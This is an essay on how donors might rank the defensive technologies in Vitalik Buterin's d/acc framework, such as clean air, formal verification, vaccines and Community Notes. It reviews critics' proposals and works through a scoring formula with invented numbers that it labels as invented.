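Anyone who funds d/acc has to leave some of it until later. Two hundred million dollars will not clean the air in every building, let alone also pay for vaccine factories and for proofs that the world's software works. Buterin's map gives little help with that choice because it groups defenses by kind, with air filters under bio defense and encryption under cyber defense. A donor would need a ranking to know which of the two should get the next million dollars.

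Oddly, d/acc does not rank its defenses, even though its central advice is to have protective inventions ready before dangerous ones arrive. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin argued that the dispute over AI was narrower than it looked, because nearly everyone in it wants the same technologies eventually and they differ over whether some must come before others. Buterin replied that the differences go deeper, because a body strong enough to enforce a pause on AI could later block technologies that most people want. They did not go on to discuss which defenses should come first.

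### What Buterin puts ahead of what

In the two d/acc essays and the interview, Buterin makes a handful of real comparisons:

| What he puts first | What comes after it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient infrastructure, as the "most underrated" physical defense | Missile shields | 2023 essay |
| Clean air, vaccines, tests and early detection | Masks, "for when other approaches fail" | 2023 essay |
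| Guarding against airborne infection | Guarding against other routes of infection | 2025 essay |
| Speeding up defenses | Restricting AI | Interview |
| Liability for harm | The soft pause | 2025 essay |
| AI as a tool, today | Brain-computer interfaces, and later a merger of humans and machines | 2025 essay |

None of these comparisons ranks one domain of defense above another. The broadest, his advice to speed up defenses before restricting AI, covers all four domains at once. He told 80,000 Hours that people could push 50 times harder on speeding up defenses than they do. He also calls resilient infrastructure "underrated," which means that it gets less attention than its importance warrants, but the most underrated defense need not be the most valuable one.

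Elsewhere Buterin supports particular defenses without comparing them to others. He wants the apps that hold people's cryptocurrency to do much more to warn them about scams. He complained in the interview that many basic protections against disease still weren't happening, though they would take no authoritarian measures and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most. He also said that fixing cybersecurity would "kneecap" every scenario in which a superintelligence hacks its way to power. He came closest to ranking a domain when he agreed with Wiblin's statement that this work is among the most important anyone is doing.

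Buterin's own spending suggests a clearer order, but it is poor evidence of what he would put first given a free choice. Bio defense got the most money, secure hardware and software came second, and the rest of the map got far less. The spending began during a pandemic, and he did not choose the amount that went to bio defense. He told 80,000 Hours that he expected CryptoRelief to get at most $25 million for its Shiba Inu coins, and it got about $470 million.

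He may also dislike rankings. In the same interview he said he likes to "half-ass every charity philosophy at the same time", as he does with diets, taking a moderate amount of each one that seems sane. Yet he also endorsed the effective altruist idea that a problem affecting a billion people matters about 1,000 times as much as one affecting a million. Taken seriously, that idea is a strong reason to find out which problems are largest.

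### The complaint that d/acc is unranked

Buterin's essays don't rank the defenses on his map, though no prominent critic seems to have said so in print. The closest published criticism comes from people who support d/acc. The objections Buterin reported hearing by 2024 were that nobody would pay for his program and that it would take too long, and a ranking would help with both.

In *d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki (2026) calls mapping "necessary but insufficient" and says the harder question is which defensive technologies work. In a companion piece, *The d/acc Ecosystem* (2026), he asks for "cartography, vetting, and capital" and proposes criteria for the vetting, but does not apply them. He also lists funding gaps, including security software, disease surveillance and local energy, but does not rank them.

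Richard Moulange, who writes about biological defense, makes a sharper complaint in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*. He says nobody seems to have gone beyond "catchy slogans" to spell out what people need to do. He is writing about defensive acceleration in general, and mainly about Clifford's version. He proposes choosing the areas that matter most, developing technologies there that favor defenders, and then making sure defenders can use them. For the first step he relies on the British government's Strategic Defence Review, which singles out chemical and biological defense as urgent. This settles the order quickly, but it leaves the choice to a central authority, a habit Buterin wants to break.

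*Beyond Defensive Technology*, an essay that treats defense as whatever preserves the status quo, objects to the map and asks for something more systematic than sorting technologies by "whether things are big or not". That is unfair to the digital half of the map, where size plays no part. The complaint has some force for the physical half, because the size of a threat doesn't show how urgent it is.

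Nielsen raised a related problem two days after the first essay appeared. Buterin had written that the pursuit of profit would not lead technology in the right directions, but Nielsen pointed out that Buterin never said how markets should change so that it would. A price on carbon is one such change. Safety and security are often public goods, so markets supply too little of them, and Nielsen thought d/acc left open how to make them more profitable. His example was the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

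Prices usually determine what gets built first, but they rank defenses badly. Moulange describes a drug company that spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine, then largely shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but most of them are poor.

Buterin's 2025 proposals answer part of Nielsen's question. Liability would make neglecting security more expensive, much as a carbon price does for pollution. Higher profits for vaccine makers are harder to combine with open recipes, but governments could pay for results instead. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation began using a $1.5 billion fund to top up the price of pneumonia vaccines for poor countries, which gave companies a reason to expand production. But someone had to choose pneumonia first, and subsidies for other defenses would also require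 someone to decide which ones matter most.

### The case for leaving it unranked

The best argument for Buterin not giving a single ranking is that a broad coalition doesn't need one. He wrote in the 2025 essay that his alternative to "domination, deceleration and doom" needs such a coalition. An official ranking would put most members' work below someone else's. It would also change less than a donor might hope, because specialists can't simply move to a higher-ranked field, for example from virology to cryptography.

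Uncertainty is another reason to spread the effort. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he gives some weight to powerful AI arriving in five years, some to 50 and some to 500, so he thinks some work for each case is worthwhile. The first dollars in a field also tend to achieve more than later ones. Suppose a donor has $100 million for two fields, and in each of them four times the money does twice as much good. If a given sum does twice as much good in field A as in field B, the best split is $80 million to A and $20 million to B, and an even split achieves only about 5 percent less. If a given sum does ten times as much good in A, the best split is about $99 million to $1 million, and an even split achieves 23 percent less. Leaving the map unranked therefore does little harm only if the domains are about equally valuable, and nobody can tell whether they are without trying to rank them.

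Buterin would also rather have the order emerge from many people's judgments than write it himself. This is the purpose of deep funding, in which jurors decide which of two projects contributed more to an outcome. The method works best when everyone knows what the outcome is. Jurors could compare two air filters by how much each contributes to clean air. But to compare clean air with verified software, they would need an outcome that both serve, such as fewer deaths from catastrophes over the next 20 years. Asking which contributes more to that outcome is very close to the kind of sweeping question that Buterin says people answer badly. Deep funding therefore looks more promising for ordering projects within a domain than for ordering the domains.

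Another reply is that defenses depend on one another, so scoring them separately makes little sense. In an example from *Beyond Defensive Technology*, good forecasts and experts hired to try to break a company's systems help insurers price its risks. Insurance keeps the company solvent after a failure, and the company can then spend more on security and forecasting. A ranking that scored forecasts in isolation would miss most of their value.

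But dependence can also be a reason to build one defense before another. If patients will share medical data only when cryptography protects it, the cryptography has to come first, however valuable the medical research may be. The starting point is open only when the dependence is circular, as it is with the insurers.

### What a ranking would have to weigh

A useful ranking would start with how much harm each tool could prevent, which depends on how likely and severe the threat is and how much of it the tool would stop. Owocki would give priority to threats that are both severe and likely, but he admits that successful defenses are hard to measure because the harm they prevent never happens. He also points out that the benefit depends on how many people use a tool. Encrypting messages makes one person slightly safer, but it makes a society much harder to spy on if everyone does it. Estimates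 of the harm a tool could prevent should therefore assume wide adoption.

Neglect matters too, because an extra dollar usually does more where few people have spent any. Resilient infrastructure would rank high on this test if Buterin is right that it is underrated, while prediction markets would rank low because large investors now fund them. But people also ignore ideas that don't work, so neglect alone is weak evidence that a defense is worth funding.

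A donor should then ask whether the tool could help attackers. Moulange recommends a test from Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Before developing a technology, Matheny would estimate how long it would take a rival nation to turn it into a weapon, and how long it would take a terrorist group with the resources of Al Qaeda in the early 2000s. AI that designs proteins helps vaccine makers and pathogen makers about equally, but Moulange argues that equal help isn't good enough in biology, where attackers start with an advantage. A pathogen copies itself and costs much less than billions of vaccine doses, and attackers can choose from more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect people.

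Moulange prefers tools that trace a pathogen to the laboratory that made it, because they deter attackers without helping them. Buterin wrote in 2023 that artificial plagues are especially worrying because nobody can tell who released them, yet his list of projects includes no tools for tracing them. Ranking the projects might have exposed that omission. Moulange's argument also supports clean air, which works against any airborne pathogen.

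The other danger is that a tool may protect the wrong people. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes a hypothetical dictator who installs AI on every computer to watch for dissent. Research that makes AI models harder to trick would normally count as a defense, but here it would stop citizens from disabling the monitor.

A timing estimate should compare the years a tool needs to reach most people, not just to be invented, with the years until the threat arrives. Moulange complains that researchers claim their software will speed up vaccine development but publish it without checking whether vaccine developers want it or can get it to run. He suggests randomized trials to measure how much a new tool helps expert defenders, like the trials that already measure how much AI helps novices in a laboratory.

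Finally, d/acc requires tools that work without central control. Owocki partly covers this by asking whether a tool is affordable and open, and whether it removes single points of failure. Moulange, by contrast, wants government scientists to get the best AI models before anyone else. His plan could rank very high or very low, depending on how much a donor cares about spreading power. Better evidence could settle many disputes about lead times or misuse, but not how much spreading power should matter.

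Owocki would also favor tools that have already worked in practice. This guards against wishful thinking, but it puts defenses against future threats at a disadvantage.

### An illustration with invented scores

The numbers in this example are invented to show how a ranking works and how easily it changes.

| Invented inputs | Harm prevented if widely adopted (0–100) | Neglect (0–1) | Safety from misuse (0–1) | Freedom from central control (0–1) | Years to wide adoption |
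|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | 60 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 15 |
| Formal verification | 50 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Open-source vaccines | 90 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Community Notes | 30 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3 |

Clean air is slow because there are so many buildings. Vaccines score low on freedom from central control because even an open recipe needs factories and regulators, and Community Notes loses points because a platform's owner can change the rules. Each tool's priority is the product of its scores and the share of it that is in place when the threat arrives:

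priority = harm × neglect × safety × freedom × share in place

The share in place is the years until the threat arrives divided by the years until wide adoption, capped at 1. Multiplying the scores works better than adding them, because with adding, a useless gadget could score well just by being neglected, harmless and decentralized.

To give decentralization no weight, a donor leaves out the freedom score. The results are as follows, with each tool's rank in parentheses:

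| Invented results | Threat in 15 years | Threat in 3 years | 15 years, no weight on decentralization | 3 years, no weight on decentralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | 43 (1) | 9 (3) | 48 (2) | 10 (4) |
| Formal verification | 24 (2) | 12 (1) | 27 (3) | 14 (3) |
| Open-source vaccines | 20 (3) | 6 (4) | 50 (1) | 15 (2) |
| Community Notes | 10 (4) | 10 (2) | 16 (4) | 16 (1) |

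With 15 years to prepare, clean air ranks first by a wide margin. With three years, only a fifth of it is in place, and it falls behind formal verification and Community Notes, which can spread faster because they are software. If the donor has 15 years but doesn't care about decentralization, vaccines rise from third place to first. If the donor has three years and doesn't care about decentralization, the original order is reversed. Two donors could agree on every fact about these tools and still fund them in opposite orders because they disagree about when the threat will come and how much central control to accept.

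The donor doesn't need to know exactly when the threat will come. With decentralization back in the formula, clean air overtakes formal verification once the threat is about eight and a half years away. A donor who is unsure can average the scores across possible dates, weighted by how likely each date is. If the threat will come in either three years or 15, clean air has the highest average unless the chance of three years is above about 84 percent. This supports Buterin's view that slow projects deserve money even from people who worry about short timelines. Delaying the threat by a year adds about three points to clean air's score, up to the fifteenth year, but adds nothing to the score for Community Notes after the third.

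The formula uses a steady rate of adoption, which probably overstates the value of slow tools. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly, so clean air might reach much less than a fifth of buildings in three years. The formula also counts a third of a program as giving a third of the protection. This is roughly right for clean air, which protects people one building at a time, but a vaccine that is only a third developed protects nobody.

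AI may also shorten the lead times. In his response to "AI 2027", Buterin agreed that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. But the scenario has AI curing cancer and even aging by 2029, and he expects defenders to speed up too. In the illustration, if AI made every tool spread three times as fast, the scores for a threat in three years would return to their original order, with 26 for clean air, 24 for formal verification, 18 for vaccines and 10 for Community Notes. If AI sped up only the software, formal verification would rise to 24, but clean air would stay at 9 because people would install filters no faster than before.
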